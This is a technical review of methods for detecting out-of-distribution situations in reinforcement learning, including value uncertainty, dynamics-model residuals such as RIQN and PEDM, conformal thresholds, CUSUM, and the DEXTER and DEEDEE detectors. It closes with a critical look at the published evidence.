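Some agents already compute value estimates $Q(s, a)$, which predict the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) uses these estimates to detect unfamiliar situations. They are a different signal from the action probabilities that failed to prompt requests for help in CoinRun.

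The method depends on distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so training reduces it in the situations the agent encounters and leaves it high elsewhere. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Sedlmeier and colleagues gave one network ten output heads, each estimating $Q(s, a)$ separately. The heads tended to agree where they had learned from plenty of data, so the variance of their estimates served as the anomaly score. The alarm threshold was the average score on training data plus one standard deviation. If those scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of normal steps would exceed it.

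The researchers tested the method in two tasks. In one, an agent walked between two rooms on a 12 × 4 grid to reach a goal. In the other, LunarLander, an agent landed a simulated spacecraft on a pad. After training, the researchers moved the start and goal positions, or the pad, further and further from their original places.

The detectors were evaluated by F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of anomalies detected) and is 1 for a perfect detector. In the grid task, the versions with ten heads scored between 0.674 after the smallest change and 0.958 after a much larger one. The lower figure is poor because, if half the samples are anomalous, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667. In LunarLander, the best result was 0.903.

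The results depended heavily on the method of estimating uncertainty. The researchers also tried dropout, which runs one network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.020 to 0.738 on the grid and never exceeded 0.484 in LunarLander. As the grid became less like the training layout, the uncertainty estimate at one point dropped sharply even though the agent was earning less reward.

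In both tasks, the agents met unfamiliar arrangements, which the definitions of sensory and semantic anomalies do not cover. Neither task contained a corrupted sensor or altered physics. Prashant and colleagues later applied the same kind of detector to four simulated control tasks. The detector distinguished rarely visited states from common ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88. When the researchers changed physical parameters such as gravity, its AUROC was only 0.38 to 0.67. The agent's uncertainty depends on the current state and action, so it does not change if a familiar action in a familiar state has a new result.

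### Plausible readings that arrive late

A detector that judges one observation at a time can miss a sensor delay. One of the anomalies in *OOD-RL-Bench* replaces each observation with the state from up to ten steps earlier, as a slow communication link might. Each delayed observation is a state the agent was in during normal operation, so its distance from the average, density and reconstruction error are all normal.

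Suppose both speed sensors in the earlier example report one second late. While the car brakes, they may read (0.5, 0.6) when its true speed is well below average. The squared Mahalanobis distance is about 0.4, far below the limit of 9.2. A detector can find the error only by comparing the readings with something else, such as the brake command, which should already have reduced them. If just one sensor is late, the two will disagree whenever the speed changes quickly, and the Mahalanobis distance may reveal the fault.

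An observation detector can become a simple dynamics detector if its input also includes the action and the next state. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, can also be computed on a vector that contains the current state, the action and the next state. Such a detector can flag a hard brake followed by almost no loss of speed, even though the braking and the speeds before and after it are each common on their own. However, it has to learn normal combinations from examples, and the longer vector makes density estimation harder.

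### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A dynamics model learns from normal data to predict the next state from the current state and action. The difference between its prediction and the next observation is the residual:

$$e_{t+1} = o_{t+1} - f(o_t, a_t)$$

A large residual suggests that the environment has responded in a new way. It can also reveal a faulty sensor, because the model predicts what the sensor should report. Random noise, for example, makes successive readings inconsistent and produces large residuals for as long as it lasts.

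A constant error is much harder to detect. Suppose an agent moves along a line, and its next position equals its current position plus its action. The agent moves forward by 1 at every step, and from step 4 its position sensor adds 5 to every reading.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Prediction from the previous reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
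| Residual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The residual is 5 when the fault begins and zero afterwards. From step 5 on, the model starts from a wrong position and predicts another wrong position, which matches the next sensor reading. If the detector misses the single jump, or an operator dismisses it as a glitch, no later residual will show that the agent is five units from where its sensor places it.

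This blind spot exists because the rule for movement is the same everywhere on the line. In Cartpole, the cart's motion does not depend on its position on the track, so a one-step model soon can no longer detect an offset in that position. The pole's fall does depend on its angle, so if a sensor reports an upright pole as leaning, the model predicts a fall that does not happen and the residual persists.

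An observation detector may catch what the dynamics model misses. A second position sensor would disagree with the faulty one at every step, and the Mahalanobis distance would stay high. A detector that checks readings against the normal range of positions would also flag an offset large enough to push them outside it. It would likewise flag an agent that had actually moved far beyond the positions it visited in training, whereas a dynamics model that had learned the rule exactly would still have zero residuals there. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* identifies this as a general gap in dynamics detectors, which cannot detect that an agent is in unfamiliar territory if each transition remains predictable.

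Forecasting further ahead gives a detector more time to catch the change. A model that predicts the position ten steps ahead from the current reading would have a residual of 5 for ten steps after the onset, rather than for one step. If the sensor drifted by 0.01 per step, the one-step residual would be 0.01 and the ten-step residual would be 0.1. Longer forecasts are also less accurate in normal conditions, so the larger residual is not always easier to detect.

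### RIQN: forecasting several steps ahead

Danesh and Fern built their detector, the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), around such forecasts. It is recurrent because it keeps a memory of earlier observations. A quantile network can estimate, for example, the value that a reading will fall below 90% of the time. By computing these values for randomly chosen percentages, the detector obtains random samples from the range of likely readings. A separate network handles each feature of the observation.

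To forecast several steps ahead, RIQN samples the next observation, treats it as real, samples the one after that, and so on up to a horizon of $\Delta$ steps. The standard version has five independently trained models that each produce eight forecasts. The anomaly score is the average distance between these 40 forecasts and the actual observation:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{40} \sum_{i=1}^{40} \lVert o_t - \hat o_t^{(i)} \rVert_1$$

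where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all features. RIQN does not receive the agent's actions. It learns which observations normally follow each other under one particular policy, which is a less direct test of the environment's dynamics than predicting the result of a known action.

Danesh and Fern tested the detector in seven simulated environments, including Cartpole, LunarLander and several walking robots. In each, they recorded 10,000 normal runs for training and 1,000 runs for every type of anomaly. Besides the four sensor faults, they used four changes to the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered body parts or motors. Each anomaly began at a random time. They avoided changes that made the agent fall or crash almost immediately, because these failures are easy to detect and leave no time for a warning.

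In the published results for one-step forecasts, RIQN has an average AUROC of about 0.96 for sensor faults and 0.83 for altered dynamics. Sensor faults were easier to detect in all seven environments except Walker2D, a two-legged robot. But altered dynamics generally hurt the agents more, so the detector was less reliable on the more harmful changes. In LunarLander, the average reward fell from 213.5 to between 124 and 186 with sensor faults, and to between 81 and 118 with altered dynamics.

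Danesh and Fern used CUSUM, a test that raises an alarm when the cumulative sum of deviations passes a threshold. RIQN detected changes after about 3 to 7 steps on average. Its false positive rate in these tests was 7 to 17% of normal steps, rather than the 3 to 7% given earlier, and Danesh and Fern thought practical use would require a rate orders of magnitude lower.

The best horizon depended on the fault. Sensor drift was much easier to detect at 10 or 20 steps than at one, as expected from the arithmetic of the drifting position sensor. A sensor that dropped to zero was harder to detect at longer horizons, because old forecasts spread its sudden effect over many steps. Averaged over all anomalies, the three horizons performed similarly, but the longer ones generally delayed detection. Memory mattered more than the choice of horizon. Replacing it with a fixed window of recent observations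 lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78 in Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, and from 0.87 to 0.80 in Ant.

### PEDM: an ensemble scored by its best guess

Haider and colleagues included the action in their detector, the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM), and limited the forecast to one step. It works as follows:

1. The trained agent runs in its normal environment for 50 episodes. The designers use 90% of the data to train the model and keep the rest to set the threshold.
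2. Five neural networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each starts from different random settings and trains on its own random resample of the data. Its output is a bell curve for each feature of the next state, described by a mean and a variance.
3. In deployment, each network draws 200 possible next states from its bell curves, which gives 1,000 guesses in total.
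4. The detector compares every guess with the state that actually follows and calculates the average squared error over the $d$ features.
5. The smallest of the 1,000 errors becomes the anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

In symbols, with $b$ for the network and $k$ for the guess,

$$z_t = \min_{b,\,k} \; \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left( \hat s^{(b,k)}_{t+1,i} - s_{t+1,i} \right)^2 .$$

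Taking the minimum error across the model's guesses keeps the detector from flagging ordinary randomness. Suppose a drone's next speed varies with a standard deviation of 2 in gusty wind and 0.1 in calm air. Even if the model is perfect, the average squared error between a guess and the outcome is 8 in the gusts and 0.02 in the calm. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms in gusts would then miss most faults in calm air. With 1,000 guesses, at least one usually lands very close to a normal outcome in either condition, so the minimum is near zero. A faulty motor that pushes the speed well outside the range of guesses still produces a high score.

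A detector that uses the minimum error could miss anomalies, because with enough guesses, one would eventually land near any outcome. Haider and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but did not observe it with 200 guesses per network, and the minimum worked better than the mean, median or maximum in their tests. An anomaly could still go undetected if a network wrongly predicts a very wide range of outcomes.

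PEDM was tested with agents trained on four simulated tasks: Cartpole, the running robot HalfCheetah, and two robot arms, Pusher and Reacher. One of five disturbances began at a random time: heavier or lighter body parts, actions multiplied by a constant, actions shifted by a constant, random noise in the actions, or an outside force on one body part. Minor disturbances changed the original values by 1%, and severe ones by up to 100%. Each type of disturbance had 100 test episodes.

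The AUROC figures below are averages over the severe disturbances. KNN scores an observation by its distance from the nearest training examples. KNN+ does the same for the combination of state, action and next state.

| Task | KNN | KNN+ | RIQN | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Pusher | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
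| Reacher | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The observation detector KNN did well on HalfCheetah because a change in dynamics often pushes an agent into unfamiliar states. In Cartpole, the agent corrected the disturbances so well that its reward fell by only 2%, and the pole stayed in familiar positions. KNN did no better than chance there, while PEDM could still detect that the actions were having unusual effects. A detector that monitors only states may therefore give no warning until a skilled agent can no longer compensate.

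For minor disturbances, PEDM's AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.58, close to chance, but the agents' rewards fell by at most 1%. Several baselines scored far below 0.5, which Haider and colleagues traced to the start of each episode. In Cartpole and Pusher, the robot briefly moves into a stable position and then stays there. Because few training samples come from this initial movement, density-based detectors give it higher anomaly scores than the slightly disturbed steps later.

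PEDM also performed well on most of the four sensor faults from Danesh and Fern's benchmark. Its average AUROC was between 0.85 and 1.00 in the seven environments. It detected drift poorly in Cartpole (0.57), Walker2D (0.63) and HalfCheetah (0.65), as expected when each step adds only a tiny error. Haider and colleagues pointed out that drift also hardly affected the agents' rewards.

That second explanation applies only to Haider and colleagues' version of the fault. In HalfCheetah, drift reduced the reward from 2,824 to 2,807 in their tests but from 2,821 to 2,002 in Danesh and Fern's. In LunarLander, however, random noise reduced the reward more in the later tests, to −129 compared with 186 in the original ones. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the original results, and the RIQN scores they list for sensor faults, 0.91 to 0.95, also differ from the ones above. RIQN and PEDM were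 therefore not compared on equal terms for sensor faults.

PEDM's threshold was also hard to set. Using the highest score on held-out normal data as the threshold gave an F1 of 0.92 in Cartpole but only 0.60 in HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's episodes are 1,000 steps long, compared with 200 in Cartpole, so its held-out data contained more chance peaks, and the highest one set the threshold too high. A threshold set this way rises with the amount of calibration data, even if the detector and the environment stay the same. Using the average score instead raised HalfCheetah's F1 to 0.83 but lowered Cartpole's to 0.62.

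### When a large residual is ambiguous

Some normal events, such as a robot's foot hitting the ground, are hard to predict, so a large residual does not always mean that something has changed. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* tested whether it helped to add a backward model, which predicts the previous state from the next one, to the usual forward model. The theory was that an intrinsically difficult transition would be hard to predict in both directions, so the detector scored the difference between the two models' likelihoods. This produced no statistically significant gain in AUROC over the forward model alone, and the forward model detected anomalies sooner.

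In the same experiments, giving the models the agent's actions raised AUROC by only 0.010, much less than Cartpole might suggest. But three of the four anomaly types in that comparison altered recorded observations, and only the fourth, a stuck actuator, changed how the environment responded. Actions should help detect changed dynamics while the states still look familiar, and the comparison mostly did not test this.

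Agents that plan with a world model, a learned simulator of their environment, already make the necessary predictions. *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models* (2023) proposed an anomaly score based on the mismatch between the states such an agent predicts and the states it observes. Reusing the agent's model avoids training another, but anything that model failed to learn also limits the detector.

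### Why disagreement is different from error

An ensemble of dynamics models offers another possible score: how much the models disagree with each other. With $M$ models, it is the variance of their predictions,

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar s_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar s_{t+1}$ is their average prediction. The actual next state does not appear in this formula. Ensemble disagreement is therefore closer to the value-based uncertainty of Sedlmeier and colleagues than to PEDM, although it uses the same kind of networks as PEDM. It measures whether the models have seen enough similar states and actions, and it can do so before the agent acts.

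Suppose five models have learned how a car brakes on dry roads. At a familiar speed, all five predict that it will stop in 20 metres. On ice, they still predict 20 metres, but the car takes 50. Their disagreement is zero, while their prediction error is 30 metres.

Haider and colleagues compared the two scores using the same trained ensemble and the severe disturbances.

| Score | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
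|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of all guesses | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Smallest prediction error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The variance score combined disagreement between the networks with the randomness each network predicted. The researchers suspected that the networks often made similar, overconfident mistakes. If a car keeps sliding, it may eventually reach speeds or angles the models have rarely encountered, and disagreement will then increase. But by then, the error will usually have revealed the problem.

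### What a conformal guarantee assumes

None of these scores alone guarantees how often the detector will be wrong, but conformal prediction can provide a guarantee by ranking them. Suppose a designer has scores from 99 normal cases. A new normal case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the 95th lowest of the original 99. This holds for any score, even one from a poor model, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed anomalies, because the calibration uses only normal cases.

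Prashant and colleagues aimed instead to guarantee a detection rate for anomalies. They trained five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild the next state using the current state as an extra input. Rare or changed transitions should be harder to rebuild than those common in training. The method sets a threshold so that a fraction $\delta$ of the rebuilding errors from the training environment fall below it, and raises an alarm when all five errors for a new transition reach that threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees a detection rate of $1 - \delta$.

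With $\delta = 0.05$, 95% of normal reconstruction errors lie above the threshold. The designers can infer that at least 95% of anomalous errors do too only if anomalies are at least as hard to reconstruct as normal transitions. This assumption is plausible for violent changes but may fail for a frozen sensor, since a constant reading could be easier to reconstruct than a normal one, and the calibration data would not reveal this. *DEEDEE* (2025), which proposes a simpler detector, also criticises the approach as sensitive to how well the model fits and reconstructs transitions.

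Using five networks weakens the guarantee further, because one error below the threshold is enough to cancel the alarm. Each error has, on average, a 5% chance of being that low. If the low errors never coincide, the alarm is cancelled in 25% of cases, so the guaranteed detection rate drops from 95% to 75% even under the favourable assumption about anomalies. By the same calculation, between 75% and 95% of normal transitions would set off an alarm. Prashant and colleagues say that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate, and they use several networks to reduce it. A larger $\delta$ would give fewer false alarms but a weaker guarantee.

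Both kinds of guarantee assume exchangeable data, but successive steps of one drive depend on each other. A car that is going fast now will still be going fast a tenth of a second later. A thousand steps from one drive therefore contain much less information than a thousand separate drives. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this by calibrating on whole trajectories. For example, a designer could take the highest score from each of 99 normal drives and use the 95th lowest as the threshold. A new drive under the same conditions would then have at least a 95% chance of finishing without a false alarm. This guarantee covers only the recognition of normal behaviour, and it no longer applies if the policy or ordinary traffic changes after calibration.

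Prashant and colleagues tested their detector in LunarLander, Ant, Cartpole and Pendulum, with 2,000 episodes in each. Half were normal, a quarter had randomly perturbed actions and a quarter had altered physical parameters. Its AUROC for the altered environments was between 0.73 and 0.81, higher than PEDM's in all four. AUROC measures how well the scores rank anomalous cases above normal ones, so checking whether the detector achieved its guaranteed detection rate would require counting the missed anomalies at each chosen $\delta$.

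## How can a slight but persistent disturbance be detected?

A disturbance too small to stand out at any single step can still do harm if it persists, but averaging over many steps can reveal it. Suppose a smudge on a car's lens shifts the apparent position of the lane by 10 cm, and ordinary camera noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm. Each reading looks normal, but the average of ten readings shows the shift because independent errors partly cancel. The standard deviation of that average is $10/\sqrt{10}$, or about 3 cm, so a shift of 10 cm is more than three standard deviations.

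A stiff robot joint can go unnoticed in the same way. If each movement falls 1% short and the dynamics model's predictions are usually off by about 3%, no single residual looks unusual. But unless the controller compensates, a hundred movements of 1 cm leave the arm a centimetre short of its target.

Nasvytis and colleagues argued that earlier benchmarks neglected such faults because they used either noise that was independent at each step or a constant change such as altered gravity. The researchers warned that a slight disturbance from a faulty joint can eventually strain the rest of a robot, and that an attacker could exploit the same weakness with false readings that stay consistent over time.

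### Autoregressive noise

To imitate persistent errors, Nasvytis and colleagues used autoregressive noise, in which each value depends partly on earlier ones:

$$Y_t = \phi_1 Y_{t-1} + \phi_2 Y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the noise at step $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random value that does not depend on the past. The two coefficients set the pattern:

- With uncorrelated noise, both coefficients are zero.
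- With 1-step correlation, only $\phi_1$ differs from zero. If it is 0.95, as in the paper's illustrations, an error of 10 cm leads on average to one of 9.5 cm at the next step and 9.0 cm at the step after that.
- With 2-step correlation, only $\phi_2$ differs from zero. Each value resembles the one two steps earlier and is unrelated to its immediate neighbours.

Three tests use this noise. In ARTS (autoregressive time series), the state never changes and the observation is a single number consisting of noise. ARNO (autoregressive noised observation) adds the noise to the observations, as a sensory anomaly. ARNS (autoregressive noised state) adds it to the state before each transition, as a semantic anomaly. Correlated noise in ARNS acts like repeated pushes in the same direction. Ten independent pushes with a standard deviation of 1 cm typically displace an object by about 3 cm, but ten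 pushes with a 1-step correlation of 0.95 displace it by about 9 cm.

In ARNO and ARNS, agents train with uncorrelated noise. Light noise reduces an agent's reward by about 1% compared with an undisturbed environment, medium noise by 25% and strong noise by 50%. At a random step in each test episode, the noise becomes correlated and stays correlated until the end. Its size is meant to remain the same, so a detector has to recognise the correlation rather than the sudden arrival of noise. ARNO uses Cartpole, Reacher and Acrobot. ARNS leaves out Acrobot, where noise in the state tended to increase the agent's reward.

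The three noise levels indicate how much uncorrelated noise harms the agent. They do not measure the harm from the change in correlation, so a correct alarm in these tests may be for a change that has little effect on the agent.

A slight but persistent disturbance is hard to detect one step at a time. PEDM scores each transition by how close its best prediction came to the next state. In ARTS, it can learn only that the next number follows a bell-shaped distribution. Correlated values of the same size also fit that distribution, so each one looks ordinary.

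### DEXTER: 794 features from ten steps

DEXTER scores a window of ten steps instead of a single transition. Nasvytis and colleagues chose this length as a compromise, because a longer window contains more of the pattern but delays detection. The detector works as follows:

1. The designers cut the observations from training into windows of ten steps.
2. For each dimension of the observation, such as speed or angle, a software library calculates 794 features of the window. They include the minimum, the median, the number of peaks, the strength of different frequencies, and the autocorrelation, which measures how closely values match those a given number of steps earlier.
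3. A separate isolation forest for each dimension learns which feature values are normal.
4. In deployment, DEXTER calculates the same features for the latest ten steps, obtains a score from each forest and averages the scores over all dimensions.

An isolation forest is a collection of random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature and cuts the data at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, until the cuts have separated the points. Unusual points take fewer cuts to separate. Suppose nine windows have average speeds between 49 and 51 km/h and a tenth averages 80. A random cut between 49 and 80 has a 94% chance of falling above 51, which isolates the tenth window at once.

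The usual score is

$$\text{score}(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c},$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of cuts needed to isolate $x$, and $c$ is the number expected for a typical point. A point that takes the typical number of cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes half as many scores about 0.71. The forest needs no examples of anomalies, which suits a detector that has only training data to learn from.

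DEXTER may respond slowly to a new fault because, three steps after the fault begins, seven of the ten observations in the window are still normal. Averaging over dimensions dilutes a fault that affects only one of them. If a robot's observations have 20 dimensions, a rise of 0.20 in one dimension's score raises the average by only 0.01. Because each forest receives a single dimension, DEXTER can also miss a disagreement between two speed sensors that each behave normally. Nasvytis and colleagues did not test noise that is correlated across dimensions and left features that combine dimensions to future work.

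### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

Even a window's score may rise only slightly. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up these small rises until they are large enough to be convincing:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A - k)$$

$A_t$ is the current anomaly score and $\bar A$ is the average score in normal conditions. The slack $k$ is a small amount subtracted at every step so that the sum tends to fall when nothing is wrong. The sum never drops below zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold $h$.

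Suppose normal scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a slight fault raises the average to 0.53. Let the slack be 0.015 and the threshold 0.15. In normal conditions, the sum tends to fall by 0.015 per step and stays near zero. After the fault begins, the sum rises by an average of 0.015 per step, so it would reach the threshold in ten steps if the scores did not vary. With random variation, detection takes about 11 steps on average.

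| Alarm rule | Average steps to detect the fault | Average steps between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any single score above 0.56 | 15 | 740 |
| Any single score above 0.591 | about 900 | 390,000 |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 0.15 | 11 | 390,000 |

CUSUM detects the fault sooner than the first single-step cutoff does and produces about one five-hundredth as many false alarms. If the cutoff is raised until its false alarms are as rare as CUSUM's, it takes about 80 times as long as CUSUM to detect the fault.

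These figures assume that the scores follow a bell curve and are independent. DEXTER's scores are not independent, because successive windows share nine of their ten observations. One odd reading affects ten scores in a row, and CUSUM counts it each time. With this slack and threshold, false alarms would be much more common than in the table.

CUSUM also works only if the disturbance shifts the score it monitors. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a plain CUSUM detector averaged an AUROC of 0.495 over nine kinds of fault, which is no better than chance. Other detectors did better even on gradual drift, the fault that should suit CUSUM best.

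DEXTER+C applies CUSUM to DEXTER's scores. It calculates $\bar A$ from half of a held-out set of normal data, then runs the test on each episode in the other half and records the episode's highest sum. The threshold is the value that only the target share of those episodes exceeds. This threshold accounts for the overlap between windows, because the windows in the calibration episodes overlap in the same way.

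CUSUM is optimal when it adds up log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable each observation is after the change than before it, and when the observations are independent and their distributions are known. For bell curves of equal width, this version has a slack of half the expected shift, as in the example. DEXTER+C adds up raw scores and has no slack, so Nasvytis and colleagues' description of CUSUM as optimal in terms of information theory does not apply to it.

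Without the slack, the sum wanders up and down even in normal conditions, so the threshold has to be higher and detection takes longer. With the independent scores of the example and a target of 1% false alarms in 200-step episodes, the threshold would be roughly 0.7, and the fault would take about 24 steps to raise the sum from zero to that level. With the slack of 0.015, a threshold of 0.11 would meet the same target, and the fault would be detected in about 8 steps. The extra delay grows with episode length, because a sum that wanders for longer reaches higher values.

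### DEEDEE: two features instead of 794

Ten numbers cannot contain 794 independent pieces of information, so many of DEXTER's features must overlap. *DEEDEE* proposed a detector that keeps the ten-step windows, the separate isolation forests and the averaging, but uses only two features per dimension. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it, using a radial basis function (RBF), which turns distance into similarity:

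$$k_t = s \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_t}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad d_t = \sum_{i=1}^{9} (x_t - x_{t-i})^2$$

If the ten readings are nearly equal, $d_t$ is close to zero and the similarity is close to its maximum, $s$. The similarity falls toward zero as the latest reading moves away from the others, and the width $\sigma$ determines how quickly.

Neither feature measures autocorrelation, and the paper does not establish why they can detect correlated noise. A calculation for pure noise suggests a possible reason. The table uses a standard deviation of 1 throughout and a coefficient of 0.95 for correlated noise.

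| Noise | Standard deviation of the window mean | Average of $d_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.32 | 18 |
| 1-step correlation | 0.92 | 3.9 |
| 2-step correlation | 0.68 | 11 |

Independent errors largely cancel within a window, so its mean stays close to zero. Correlated errors tend to have the same sign, so the mean varies about three times as much. Neighbouring errors are also more alike, so $d_t$ falls and the similarity rises. Both features therefore respond indirectly to correlation, even if the noise is no larger. The 2-step pattern changes both features less. In a real task, the agent's own movements make these differences harder to detect.

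Using both features worked slightly better than using either alone. Over the 12 ARNO tests in the paper, the average AUROC was 0.78 with the mean alone, 0.82 with the similarity alone and 0.86 with both. In the 12 ARNS tests, the averages were 0.74, 0.74 and 0.79. DEXTER, with all its features, averaged 0.81 in the same ARNO tests and 0.70 in the ARNS tests. The extra features may have added more noise than information to its score.

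### Results in the correlated-noise tests

The figures below are AUROCs averaged over the noise levels and both kinds of correlation. Online changepoint detection (OCD) is a statistical method that looks for changes in the average of many data streams.

| Test | OCD | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.86 | not tested |
| ARNO, Cartpole | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
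| ARNO, Acrobot | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.88 | not tested |
| ARNO, Reacher | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| ARNS, Cartpole | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| ARNS, Reacher | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

In a comparison by Nasvytis and colleagues, DEXTER had the highest AUROC of any detector in 17 of 18 ARNO settings and 11 of 12 ARNS settings. PEDM was close to chance in most of them, as expected, because it checks one transition at a time. The exception was 1-step noise on Reacher's observations, where PEDM scored between 0.81 and 0.87. With 2-step noise in the same task, it scored about 0.50.

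The Reacher arm was also difficult for DEXTER. When 1-step noise disturbed the arm's state, DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.56. DEEDEE scored between 0.70 and 0.87 in those settings, so the observations contained a usable signal.

Detection times show a similar divide. DEXTER+C took 20 to 28 steps on average in ARTS, 13 to 38 in Cartpole and 8 to 43 in Acrobot. PEDM+C, which applies the same cumulative test to PEDM's scores, averaged 200 steps in ARTS. A missed anomaly counts as the full length of the episode, so PEDM+C detected essentially nothing there. DEXTER+C did little better with 1-step noise in Reacher's state, averaging 194 to 199 steps.

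DEEDEE also trains much faster. On 45 episodes of 100 steps from Pusher, training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM, 15 minutes for OCD and 20 minutes for DEXTER. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* later re-implemented DEXTER and also found it slow to train, with fitting times of 2 to 100 minutes depending on the environment.

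Slow scoring may be a bigger problem than slow training, because training happens only once. In the re-implementation, DEXTER needed a median of 18 milliseconds to score each transition and 117 milliseconds in the most demanding environment. A robot that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per step, so the detector would use almost all of that time or fall behind.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

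Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of AUROC and one minus AUROC, which makes useless detectors look slightly useful. Suppose an uninformative detector's AUROC varies by chance around 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Replacing every value below 0.50 with one minus that value raises the average to 0.54. PEDM's averages of 0.57 in ARNS and 0.59 in ARNO may therefore be even closer to chance than they appear, and so may DEXTER's weakest results in Reacher.

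The convention could also hide the fact that a detector's scores fall when an anomaly begins. DEXTER+C raises an alarm only when scores are unusually high, so its short detection times in ARTS, Cartpole and Acrobot indicate that DEXTER's scores rose in those environments. Many detection times in Reacher are long, so they are much weaker evidence that scores rose there.

DEXTER+C also computes its sum differently when setting the threshold than it does in deployment. In deployment, the sum resets to zero whenever it would become negative, but the algorithm printed in the paper omits this reset during calibration. Suppose the sum in a normal episode falls to −0.4 and then climbs to 0.3. Calibration records a maximum of 0.3, but with the reset, the same scores would produce a maximum of 0.7. The threshold is therefore too low, which makes false alarms more frequent.

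The error is probably modest. If the scores are independent and as likely to deviate upwards as downwards, a target of 1% false alarms per episode produces a rate of about 2%. The released code may include the reset even though the printed algorithm does not. The paper gives the target rate but not the rate that DEXTER+C achieved on normal test episodes, which would show whether its detection times depended on extra false alarms.

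The results also do not isolate the benefit of CUSUM, because Nasvytis and colleagues report detection times only for the versions that use it. The re-implementation tested DEXTER with and without CUSUM on other faults, mostly not correlated over time. Adding CUSUM barely changed the AUROC (0.905 without it and 0.900 with it) but increased the average delay from 46 to 132 steps.

The two delays are not directly comparable. Without CUSUM, the researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of normal steps would exceed it, so some quick detections may have been false alarms that happened to occur soon after the disturbance began. With CUSUM, they set the threshold from the highest sum in each normal episode, and the length of these episodes (500 or 1,000 steps) may have raised it. A fair test would compare the delays at the same false positive rate per episode.

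The size of the noise raises another doubt. If the random values $\varepsilon_t$ keep the same spread while $\phi_1$ changes from 0 to 0.95, the standard deviation of the noise eventually grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2}} \approx 3.2.$$

To keep the noise at its original size, the simulator has to shrink $\varepsilon_t$ to about 31% of its former spread. Nasvytis and colleagues state that the size stays constant, but their paper doesn't describe this adjustment. Without it, a detector could succeed by detecting louder noise, and *DEEDEE* raises the question of whether its detector mainly responds to the appearance of any noise. PEDM's result in ARTS is some evidence against the louder-noise explanation. If the noise had tripled, many values would have fallen outside the range PEDM predicted, and its AUROC should have been well above 0.51. Testing the detectors on louder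 but uncorrelated noise, and on correlated noise of verified size, would separate the effects of loudness and correlation.

Scores that drift during normal episodes can also inflate a detector's results, but drift probably does not explain DEXTER's lead. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* checked for drift by labelling the later steps of normal episodes as anomalous. Eight of 15 detectors, including PEDM, appeared to detect these non-existent anomalies, but DEXTER and DEXTER+C did not.

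Several claims in the text of *DEEDEE* do not match its tables. The paper reports that its detector beat PEDM in all 12 ARNO tests, but the table shows a loss with strong 1-step noise in Reacher, 0.82 against 0.87. It also reports seven wins over DEXTER in those tests, but the table shows six wins, one tie and five losses. The paper also appears to overstate DEXTER's scores for altered body mass in Reacher, which makes DEEDEE look worse by comparison. It lists 0.85 and 0.88, whereas Nasvytis and colleagues had reported 0.71 and 0.73. The higher figures are identical to DEXTER's results for the same fault in Pusher, so they look like a copying error.

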